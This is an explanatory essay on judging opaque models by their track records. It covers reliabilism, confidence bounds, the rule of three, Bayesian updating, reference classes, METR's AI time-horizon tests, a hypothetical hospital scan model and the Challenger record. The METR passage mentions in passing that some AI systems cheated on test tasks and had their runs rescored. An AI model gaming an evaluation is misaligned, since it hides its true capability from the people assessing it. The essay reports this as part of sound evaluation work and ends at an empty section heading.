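# How large and varied a track record must be to justify trusting a model

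## What it means to trust a model on its record

People rely on a thermometer, a drug or a colleague's judgement largely because it has proved reliable before. They do the same with models, meaning here computer programs that take an input, such as an image or a question, and return an answer. A model's track record is the set of its past trials whose outcomes are known. Trusting a model because it has often been right becomes hard to defend when nobody can follow how it works and its track record is nearly the only evidence for deciding whether to rely on its next answer. Statisticians, engineers who estimate how often equipment breaks down, medical researchers and philosophers of science have all worked on parts of the question of how much past success, and what kind, would justify that trust.

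Philosophers call the second of these conditions epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys, who introduced the term, counted a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, describe this as a failure to reach and check every step. A programmer who understands the hardware could account for each step of a program that prints two words, but no human, however diligent, could do the same for most scientific computing in the time available. If following the steps cannot justify believing a result, the justification has to come from something else.

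### Being reliable and having evidence of it

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, reached this view by comparing ways of forming beliefs that people distrust, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, with ways they accept, such as perception, memory and good reasoning. He proposed that the two groups differ in how often they lead to error. On this view, justification comes in degrees. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better-justified belief about it than someone who glimpsed it from far away, because hasty looks at distant objects mislead more often. A process need not be perfectly reliable to justify a belief, and Goldman thought the ordinary notion of justification too vague to set a minimum.

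Durán and Formanek adapted the view to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) extends it to machine learning. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it, and a reliable system is one whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. The view is appealing for opaque models because nobody has to look inside them.

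A hospital choosing between a reliable model and an unreliable one that looks the same from outside needs evidence of reliability. Goldman held that a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified, as when she remembers a fact correctly but has forgotten her grounds for it. By the same reasoning, a doctor who happens to use a reliable model has justified beliefs even if she has never seen a test result. Goldman may be right about justification, but his account doesn't help the hospital choose. Durán and Formanek noticed that standard reliabilism cannot explain why scientists check their simulations at all, and they added the requirement that a researcher who thinks a checking procedure is reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so. Those reasons may need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot say where the chain ends.

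A track record is evidence of this kind, and it can mislead. Durán and Formanek borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, but a bad machine can also make one good cup by luck. Durán therefore writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". By reliability he means a propensity, which is what the algorithm would do over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. He contrasts this with what he calls Goldman's frequentist version, but Goldman's 1979 paper leaves open whether a "tendency" to produce truth is a long-run frequency or a propensity, because people ordinarily assume the two are about the same. The distinction matters a good deal for a finished series of trials, because the decision depends on the model's propensity, and only the frequency in the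 series can be counted.

Other evidence can bear on the propensity too. Durán sorts reliability indicators into technical performance, the soundness of the scientific concepts in the program, and scrutiny by scientific and other communities. He thinks performance alone is not enough. His main example is a neural network (a program that adjusts its own settings to fit examples) that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort some 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation of the groups and 0.5 is chance. Durán denies that this score justified believing anyone to be a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the program did not take into account. Part of his objection is about the record. He doubts, for instance, that the score would have been as high on a larger and more diverse set of faces,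 and more trials could settle that. The rest, that "criminal" is the wrong sort of thing to read off a face, is about what the score means, so more trials of the same sort would not resolve it.

### Failure rates, bounds and Bayes' rule

A trial is one use or test of the model that someone can score as a success or a failure. The failure rate is the probability that the model fails on one trial drawn from a stated range of uses. If the failure rate is 1 in 200, a thousand trials will produce five failures on average, though a particular thousand may well produce two or nine. The definition includes the range of uses because the same model can have different failure rates on clear and blurred images.

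A failure rate also counts equally every error that its user classes as a failure. Humphreys objects to reliabilism on this basis, arguing that some errors are so serious that a single one should end our confidence in an algorithm, even though it barely changes the overall rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of a face-recognition program that has a flawless history of identifying suspects. Forensic experts would vouch for it in court because of that history, and would accept a very rare misidentification as unavoidable with any fallible method. The person misidentified might disagree, particularly if no DNA evidence were available to correct the error. Counting serious errors separately and measuring how often they occur meets part of the objection, because many easy successes can then no longer hide a serious mistake. It doesn't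 answer Humphreys's stronger claim that one such error is enough to end our confidence, whatever the rate.

An evaluator can only estimate a model's failure rate from a sample of trials, and samples vary. A model that fails 1% of the time will get through 100 independent trials without a failure about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. Statisticians therefore report a bound along with the observed rate. If a model fails twice in 100 independent trials, the observed rate is 2%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 6.2%. A model with a true rate of 6.2% would fail two or fewer times in only 5% of such samples, and the method rules out higher rates because they would make that result even less likely.

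The 95% confidence level describes how reliably the method gives a correct bound. If a thousand evaluators each drew their own sample and computed a bound this way, at most about fifty should get a bound below the true rate. An evaluator who can tolerate only fewer such mistakes has to accept a looser bound. At 99% confidence, the same two failures in 100 trials give a bound of about 8.1%. Neither 95% nor 99% is the probability that this particular model is safe, although people often read confidence levels that way.

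All of these calculations assume that trials are independent, meaning that, given the failure rate, the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. A model that misses 1% of dangerous findings will miss two unrelated ones in a row about once in 10,000 pairs. But if the pair is two images of the same faint shadow in the same patient, a model that misses the first will probably miss the second as well, and the chance of missing both may be close to 1 in 100. Successes are correlated in the same way, so the second image adds little evidence. In the extreme case, if a program always gives the same output for the same input, 100 successes on a single image provide no more evidence than one.

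Bayes' rule answers the question that confidence levels leave alone, namely how probable a claim about the model is in the light of its record. It needs a prior, the probability given to the claim before the trials, and it returns a posterior, the probability after them. The link between the two is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observed results are if the claim is true, divided by how probable they are if it is false. In terms of odds the rule is a multiplication,

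posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model is either good and fails 1% of the time or poor and fails 10% of the time, and that it passes 20 independent trials in a row. A good model does this with probability 0.82 and a poor one with probability 0.12, a likelihood ratio of about 6.7. Someone who began with a 50% probability that the model was good should now give 87%, and someone who began at 20% should give 63%. If the model then fails the twenty-first trial, the odds that it is good fall by a factor of ten, because a poor model is ten times as likely to fail. The person who began at 50% should now give 40%, which is lower than where they started. The exact figures depend on the two failure rates chosen, but one failure typically shifts the odds much more than one success when the claim being tested is that failures are rare.

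### How many trials, and how different

The calculations above deal only with the size of a record, not its variety. They assume that the trials came from the same range of uses as the decisions to follow. Goldman observed that a conclusion about a population is better justified if it rests on random sampling or widely varied instances than if it rests on instances from a narrow sector.

The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows that a track record can grow longer without becoming more varied. Engineers had reused guidance software from its predecessor, Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to convert a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. The rocket veered under extreme stress and destroyed itself. Durán points out that the system had worked on all the earlier occasions. But another hundred Ariane 4 flights would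 not have exposed the fault, because Ariane 4 did not fly the trajectory that produced the oversized number.

A machine learning model can build a good record for the wrong reasons without anyone noticing. Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) describes a case, drawn from work by DeGrave and colleagues, in which a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays. The images of patients without the disease come from one public collection and those of patients with it from another. The model does extremely well in testing, but part of its success comes from features that distinguish the collections, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Ten times as many test images from the same two collections would have produced the same score, while images from a third would have lowered it. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes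 it as common for models to achieve impressive accuracy under training conditions and then fail unexpectedly in real use.

Vandenburgh goes beyond the need for a wider test and argues that a low failure rate, however well established, does not make a model trustworthy. Trust, he says, requires that users be in a position to know the model's answers are correct, and knowledge requires that the belief could not easily have been wrong. A model that relies on the space above the shoulders could easily have been wrong, because the patient might have stood differently. Reliabilists can reply that such a flaw matters only if it causes errors in practice. Both sides have reason to want trials in which the patient stands differently, but they disagree about a model that passes those trials as well and still appears to use the wrong features.

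### An example: 3,000 scans without a failure

Suppose a model reads chest scans and flags anything dangerous. A failure is a missed life-threatening finding, and false alarms do not count. The model's developers have checked it on 3,000 scans without a failure, so its record is clean. The scans come from 300 patients, 10 from each, and the patients come from 5 hospitals, 60 from each. Nobody can explain in useful detail how the model reaches its readings, and a hospital is considering letting it read scans that no doctor will look at afterwards.

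Three thousand successes sound like a great many. Before relying on them, the hospital would have to ask:

- On which patients and scans will it use the model, and how rare must a missed finding be there? Vandenburgh notes that where 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports it will be right about most of them. Likewise, a scan with nothing dangerous on it gave this model no opportunity to fail.
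- If all 3,000 trials were independent, how high could the true failure rate still be?
- Ten scans of one patient resemble each other, and so perhaps do sixty patients of one hospital. How many independent trials is the record worth?
- Had the developers already used these scans, to train the model or to choose between versions of it? Who established that it missed nothing, and how?
- Would the next few months of checking be better spent on more scans from the same five hospitals, or on a sixth?
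- Why should success in places that differ confirm more than the same number of successes in one place, if indeed it does?
- What can the hospital do if the failure rate it needs is so low that nobody could collect enough scans to demonstrate it?
- How much weight should it give to what it knew before the tests, such as the performance of an earlier version?
- With all of that settled, what would the record entitle a doctor to believe about the next scan?

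## Deciding what the record must show

The hospital cannot tell whether 3,000 clean trials are enough until it has decided which outcomes count as failures, which scans the failure rate must hold for, and how high a rate it could accept. It should decide this before looking at the results, because someone who has seen them can adjust the definitions until the model passes. For example, they could reclassify a missed nodule as a borderline finding, or dismiss a clinic where the model did badly as unusual.

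### Errors that matter more than their number

In the scan example a failure is a missed life-threatening finding, so a missed rib fracture does not count. Humphreys objects that one grave error can end our confidence however low the failure rate, which suggests that even this definition may be too coarse. He reasons by analogy with people. A bad enough mistake can make us doubt that someone knows a subject at all, however often they have been right.

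Durán grants that this is a real challenge but denies that one such error always rules out trust. He distinguishes systematic errors from random ones, which are one-off faults in execution, such as two parts of a program finishing in the wrong order. He compares a random error to a wrong guess by a student who understands the mathematics, and he thinks trust can survive it. To tell whether an error was random, one runs the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

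After a systematic error, users need to re-examine the evidence that justified their trust. Where circumstances have changed, as when people began to wear surgical masks in front of face-recognition systems, Durán recommends suspending trust until the old circumstances return or someone adapts the program. Where the evidence was of the wrong kind, as with the network that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals, users must replace that evidence. In other cases, nobody thought to check for the problem. For example, NarxCare, a program that scores patients for misuse of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán recommends that doctors check such flags against the patient's history, and he allows the judgement of the relevant community to override an earlier verdict on the program.

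The hospital learns little from the rerun test. A neural network with fixed settings will usually return the same reading for the same scan, so almost every error will recur. An error that recurs is not a computing fluke, but it might affect one scan in a million or every scan of a patient with a pacemaker. The hospital can find out which only by testing the model on similar scans.

Counting serious errors separately, with their own tolerable rate, can reveal a problem that the overall failure rate hides. Suppose a model makes 60 minor errors in 3,000 independent trials, and then someone discovers that it also made one catastrophic error. The overall failure rate barely changes, from 2.00% to 2.03%. But if the hospital had required catastrophic errors to occur no more than once in 100,000 scans, a model that only just met this requirement would have about a 3% chance of making at least one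 in 3,000 trials. One error is then strong evidence that the model falls short. If the hospital had accepted one in 1,000, it should have expected about three, and a single error would be no reason to give up on the model. We can therefore reach much of Humphreys's verdict with ordinary statistics, provided that someone has said beforehand which errors are serious. Durán notes that Humphreys gives no rule for identifying serious errors and leaves that to the relevant community.

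Setting a separate tolerable rate for harmful errors doesn't account for harmless errors that reveal a flaw in the model. Durán mentions a well-known classifier that was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to look for snow in the background. Calling a husky a wolf harms nobody, but the mistake shows that the program was using the wrong feature, which casts doubt on its correct answers as well. The sensible response is to collect more cases that share the suspicious feature and measure the failure rate on them. Humphreys's position is strongest when nobody can identify the shared feature, because then there is no way to tell which of the other answers to doubt.

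Whether an output is an error can depend on the patient. BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery company, used its software to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19, and the drug proved highly effective against the symptoms. But it also makes patients more susceptible to other viruses such as herpes, which can be dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Durán would still trust the software for other patients. That seems reasonable, but it means that we can score the recommendation as a success or a failure only for a specified group of patients.

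### Which uses the rate refers to

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how the mix of test cases affects a measured success rate. A program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its supplier has promised a customer in Germany that it will be right 90% of the time. The customer hires two testers. One uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both measurements are correct, but the first tester would accept the program and the second would reject it. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and on that mix the program is right 90.7% of the time. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the success rates for cats and dogs by their shares of the German mix.

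The differences can be much larger than ten percentage points. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often its coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks in many steps, succeed without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. An overall rate for "research tasks" would depend mostly on the mix of tasks counted. The hospital has a milder version of this problem, because its record contains 60 patients from each of five hospitals, regardless of their sizes or the kinds of patient they treat.

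Weighting works once someone has decided the range of uses, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say how to decide it. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. Under reliabilism, her belief that it is a maple is justified only if a reliable process produced it. But the events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and only a repeatable type of process can be reliable. Her belief came from seeing, which is fairly reliable, and from recognising a maple by its leaves, which is much more reliable. It also came from classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people usually do badly, although here the obstruction was a pane of glass. The problem is to say which of these types determines whether she is justified.

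Conee and Feldman require that an answer to the question of which type to use follow from a principle, give plausible verdicts, and not simply sort beliefs into those with good evidence and those without. Otherwise, they say, it is like explaining why horses win races by saying that they are the suitable type of horse, then picking out the suitable ones by looking at who won. They considered answers from common sense, science and context and thought the prospects "worse than bleak". The next scan that the hospital's model reads also belongs to several types. It is a chest scan, a scan of a smoker, and a scan from a ten-year-old machine, and the model may have a different failure rate on each type. If the hospital narrows the type until it contains only this scan, a program that always gives the same answer to the same scan has a failure rate of either 0 or 1, and the record no longer helps.

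Buijsman, whom Durán cites, argues that a model's reliability must be judged over a narrower range than all possible inputs. Nearly every image-recognition model would be unreliable over all possible images, since most of them are noise. Models can also fail on realistic pictures. One that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions got 97% of possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Buijsman thinks people are still justified in relying on such models for ordinary photographs, so the failures on strange ones cannot all count.

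He proposes counting cases that resemble the one at hand in both the input and the content of the answer. Some programs that infer gender from a photograph were right about 99% of the time for white men and 65% of the time for the group on which they did worst. On his account, a user can be justified in believing such a program's answer about a white man's face but not its answer about a black woman's. The content matters because a model may be good at recognising hammers and bad at recognising printers. To judge the answer "hammer", one should look at the cases where the model gave that answer and those where it should have but did not.

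Buijsman adds that the range must not be too small, or chosen by looking for cases where the process succeeds. Someone who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right, but no sensible range would contain only that problem.

This is a good guide, although it can be hard to tell which cases are "similar". Two scans can be almost identical pixel by pixel while only one of them contains a small tumour. A hospital has an easier task than a theory of justification, since it needs a range of cases that suits one decision and can choose it by asking where it will use the model. To divide that range, Wiesbrock suggests splitting the cases into classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class. He admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. They would need trials in every class to know when to stop, and each split leaves fewer trials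 per class.

The range also has limits in time. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, complains that reliabilists seldom say which period's results determine whether a process is reliable now. Storm forecasting has improved with better instruments and may get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. Suppose a forecaster was right 60% of the time for twenty years and then 90% of the time for two, with the same number of forecasts each year. The success rate is 63% if the whole history counts and 90% if only the last two years do. Frise considers both ways of counting, along with several others, and argues that each leads to implausible conclusions about which beliefs are justified.

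He also insists that this problem differs from Conee and Feldman's, because somebody could settle that the relevant process is "forecasting from satellite images" and still not know which years to include. For the hospital, the recent period is the better choice, even though it leaves fewer trials. The hospital will use the current version of the model on next year's patients, and results from an earlier version are only indirect evidence of how well that will work. Even an unchanged version can get worse as patients and equipment change.

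### When most of the record is about something else

Once the range is clear, a long record can turn out to contain few relevant trials. The tests that METR, a non-profit, runs on AI systems are an unusually well-documented case. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation gives each system a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled human. Reviewers rescore runs in which the system cheated, and METR then fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The system's "time horizon" is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

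The version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. The previous version had 170 tasks, 14 of them that long. The upper end of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the older set and 2.3 times with the newer one. METR still called its intervals "very wide", and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

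A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, explains why the other 197 tasks didn't help more. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take a human up to four minutes and 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. When a system nearly always succeeds on hour-long tasks, another success on a four-minute task gives almost no information about the task length at which it begins to fail half the time. METR has since published an update with tasks far longer than those in this set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

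Short tasks can affect the estimate for long ones only through the fitted curve, which assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for the systems hardly changed between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR had assumed. Getting from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than getting from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

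Even in the middle of the range, an agent's success rate can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average of about 50% is reasonably accurate for the group but a poor estimate for most of the individual tasks.

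The hospital's record is similarly limited. If 2% of the 3,000 scans contained something life-threatening, the model could have missed it in only 60 of them.

### How low the rate must be

No track record makes a claim about a failure rate certain, so anyone who accepts the claim risks being wrong, which philosophers call inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists therefore cannot avoid value judgements, since how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought we should require much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and pointed out that a scientist who reports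 a probability has already accepted that the probability is correct.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about what some slides of liver tissue showed. Classing the doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than classing them as healthy. Jeffrey's reply doesn't deal with this very well, because the probabilities he wants scientists to report depend on how somebody classified the slides. Doctors who check the scan model's readings face the same choice whenever they are unsure whether a shadow was life-threatening. If they count none of the doubtful cases as failures, the record will look better than it should.

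A more serious mistake is a reason for the hospital to demand more confidence, say 99% instead of 95%, and a lower failure rate. How low the rate must be depends on how many scans the model will read and how many misses the hospital can accept. At one failure in 1,000, a model that reads 100,000 scans a year will miss about 100 life-threatening findings, while one that reads 1,000 scans a year at a small clinic will miss about one. If the hospital could accept ten misses a year, it would need a rate of one in 10,000 scans.

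These rates are per scan, and they look quite different when the hospital counts only the scans with life-threatening findings. If 2% of its 100,000 scans contain one, there are 2,000 such scans a year, and a model that misses 100 of them misses one in 20. When the model reports that a scan contains nothing dangerous, it is wrong about once in 1,000 times. Two people can disagree about whether the model is any good merely because they are using different rates. A patient who has a tumour will care about the one in 20, while a doctor deciding whether to believe a reassuring report needs the one in 1,000. Buijsman's advice to attend to the content of the answer also supports using the doctor's rate.

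The hospital could set an absolute limit of ten misses a year, on the ground that more than ten avoidable tragedies would be unacceptable whatever the alternative. Or it could compare the model with its doctors, as people usually do when they judge automated cars against human drivers. Suppose the doctors miss one life-threatening finding in 20 and the model misses one in 25. The model would then miss 80 a year where the doctors miss 100. It would fail the absolute limit by a wide margin, but rejecting it would lead to 20 more missed findings a year, so Rudner's argument also applies to the mistake of rejecting a model that does better than the doctors.

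Comparing the model with humans seems to me the better starting point when it would replace people already doing the work, but this requires measuring the human rate too, which may be harder to establish than the model's. METR's time horizons depend on such human measurements. The people METR hired were skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but they had less context for each task than someone doing it as part of a job, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take.

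METR also averaged only the successful human attempts. In a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failed human attempts raised the systems' time horizons by 28–47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' growth rate hardly changed, but a hospital comparing a model with its doctors needs accurate levels. It would have to measure both on the same mix of scans and check that the model's additional successes do not come with new failures on cases that any doctor would catch.

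An absolute target removes the need to measure human performance, but a strict one requires a larger and more reliable test. METR says it doesn't report the length of task at which a system succeeds 99% of the time because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

For the scan model, the hospital might settle on a mixture of standards, requiring the model to miss fewer life-threatening findings than the doctors do and no more than one in 200. Both limits would apply to adult chest scans from its own machines and to the version it intends to install. At 2,000 such findings a year, the second limit allows ten misses, or one per 10,000 scans. The hospital can compare the 3,000 clean trials directly with this per-scan limit only if dangerous findings were about as common in those trials as they are among its own patients.

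## How many trials without a failure are enough

A hospital will accept no more than one missed finding in 10,000 scans, and its model has read 3,000 scans without missing any. The hospital needs to know how likely a worse model would be to produce the same record by luck. If the scans are independent, a model that misses one finding in 1,000 scans, ten times the limit, has about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of missing nothing in 3,000 scans. A model that misses one in 5,000, twice the limit, has a 55% chance. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model's miss rate is below one in 1,000, but hardly any evidence that it is below one in 5,000.

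### The rule of three

In general, a model with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

People can estimate the bound in their heads. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, this "rule of three" gives a bound of 3%, and the exact formula gives 2.95%. After ten, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

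Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their subject was the "zero numerator", a result such as no complications in 50 patients, which readers easily take to mean that there is no risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) did the same for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some surgeons were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. The paper recommended the rule for series of more than 30. By the exact formula, a surgeon who has removed 50 gallbladders without cutting a bile duct cannot rule out a rate of one cut duct in 17 operations.

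| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, but going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more. Some software reports two-sided intervals, which split the 5% error probability between the two ends and give an upper limit of about 3.7/n after n trials without a failure, instead of 3/n.

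For the scan model, 3,000 clean trials give an upper bound of one miss in 1,000 scans, but only if the trials are independent, and ten scans of the same patient are not. The hospital's limit is ten times lower, so it would need about 30,000 clean scans. The track record is also too short if we count only the scans that show something dangerous. If there were 60 of these and the model missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 4.9%. That is just below the doctors' 5%, but far above the hospital's other limit of one in 200, which would take 598 such scans without a miss.

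A developer can also get a clean record by making the model raise more false alarms. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, designed a test for programs that estimate shoppers' ages at self-service tills, where the serious mistake is to take a child for an adult. They simulated a program whose estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of three years, and ran it on 60, 600 and 1,500 simulated people aged 12 to 17. Each time, they set the cut-off age at the highest estimate for any child, so the program always passed. In the test with 600 children, the highest estimate was almost 27, and a till using that cut-off would have challenged 29% of adults.

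Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the cut-off after the test could make the program look more reliable than it is. The bound still holds for this particular choice, as long as the test children are a random sample of those who will use the till. If the cut-off is so low that more than a fraction p of all children would get past it, all n test children must have come from the remaining 1 − p, and the chance of that is at most (1 − p)^n, as before. But the clean record doesn't show how many adults the till will challenge. The scan model's record doesn't count false alarms as failures either, so a model that flagged every scan would never fail. The hospital needs to see the false-alarm rate as well.

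### Records with a few failures

If the model had missed one finding in 3,000, the hospital would again need the failure rate p at which a result at least this good has only a 5% chance. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n and the chance of exactly one is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), so the bound is the value of p at which the two add up to 0.05. For large n, the bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. In 3,000 trials, these are 0.16%, 0.21% and 0.26%.

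*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, includes a short proof that the true failure rate is above the calculated bound no more than 5% of the time. This can happen only if there were so few failures that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower had less than a 5% chance. Together, such counts turn up less than 5% of the time.

The first failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate by more than half, and later ones raise it by less. Three failures in 10,000 trials give a bound of 0.078%, which is lower than the 0.1% from 3,000 trials without a failure, so the longer record is stronger evidence of reliability despite its failures.

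### The likely rate and the next scan

The upper bound is the highest failure rate that the record doesn't rule out, but people often treat it as the likely rate. If the scan model failed once in 1,000 scans, it would have had a 5% chance of producing its failure-free record. That chance would be about 50% at one failure in 4,300 scans and 97% at one in 100,000. A failure rate of zero would make the record most likely, but nobody should believe that rate either.

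*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as an estimate when making a decision can lead to the riskier choice. Suppose an established drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 500, and a new one has caused none in 1,000 patients. The new drug's upper bound is 0.3%, which looks worse than the old drug's rate of 0.2%. A doctor who compared these two figures would stay with the old drug out of caution, even though it is probably the more dangerous one. A drug as risky as the old one would have had only a 14% chance of causing no serious reactions in 1,000 patients.

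*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the error grows when people combine several bounds. If surgeons have performed a ten-step operation 300 times without a mishap, the rule of three gives each step a risk of up to 1%, and adding these gives 10% for the whole operation. But applying the rule directly to the 300 operations gives a bound of 1%. The sum is too high because it is very unlikely that all ten steps are as dangerous as their bounds allow and that none of them caused a mishap.

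Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession answers a different question, namely how probable it is that the next trial will fail. After n trials without a failure, the answer is 1/(n + 2). The rule comes from Bayes' rule with a prior that treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials each rate p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the weighted average of the rates is

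∫p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For the scan model this is one in 3,002, or 0.033%, a third of the upper bound. On the same assumptions, the chance that the model will also get through the next 3,000 scans without a miss is only 50%. If it reads 100,000 scans in a year, the hospital should expect about 33 misses.

Laplace's rule needs independent trials, like the rule of three, and a prior that is odd for anything people have built to work. Before the first test, that prior gives the model a 50% chance of failing on the next scan and a 90% chance of having a failure rate above one in ten. The choice of prior still matters after 3,000 trials without a failure. Harold Jeffreys's prior, which is also common and meant to be neutral, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and leads to a failure probability of about one in 6,000, half of Laplace's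 figure. The two would still differ by a factor of two after a million trials without a failure. Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise, and added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident than the count alone would justify.

### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. If we treat those flights as independent trials with the same risk, the 95% upper bound on the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7% per flight, so the record was consistent with an average of one loss every nine flights.

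The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He thought the managers exaggerated reliability "to the point of fantasy".

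The flights before the Challenger disaster did little to decide between these figures. A run of 24 successes was almost certain if the managers were right, and it still had a 79% chance if the engineers were. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have given the managers' figure a 56% probability after all 24 flights. The loss of the twenty-fifth flight was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' figure, and it should have cut the probability of the managers' figure to about 0.1%. Shuttles eventually flew 135 times and two were lost, about one in 68 flights.

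No flight record could have justified the managers' confidence, since showing a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 flights without a loss. Feynman traced their confidence partly to an argument by NASA officials that a manned flight's probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". He wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The range safety officer had counted earlier rocket launches and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, with many of the failures in new designs. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for a mature solid-fuel rocket, of which the shuttle had two, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

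Feynman also objected to counting the earlier flights as plain successes. On several of them, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the designers had never intended. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth that would have made a seal fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. He compared their reasoning to taking comfort from having survived the first shot in Russian roulette. By the formula above, the risk could still be as high as 95% after one survival.

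He found the same thing in the main engines. The aviation regulator's rules treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but some people at NASA proposed counting only a complete break. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," he wrote. If engineers had scored each flight by whether the seals and blades behaved as designed, they would have had many failures to learn from, and a much better idea of the risk, well before January 1986.

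### What a clean safety benchmark proves

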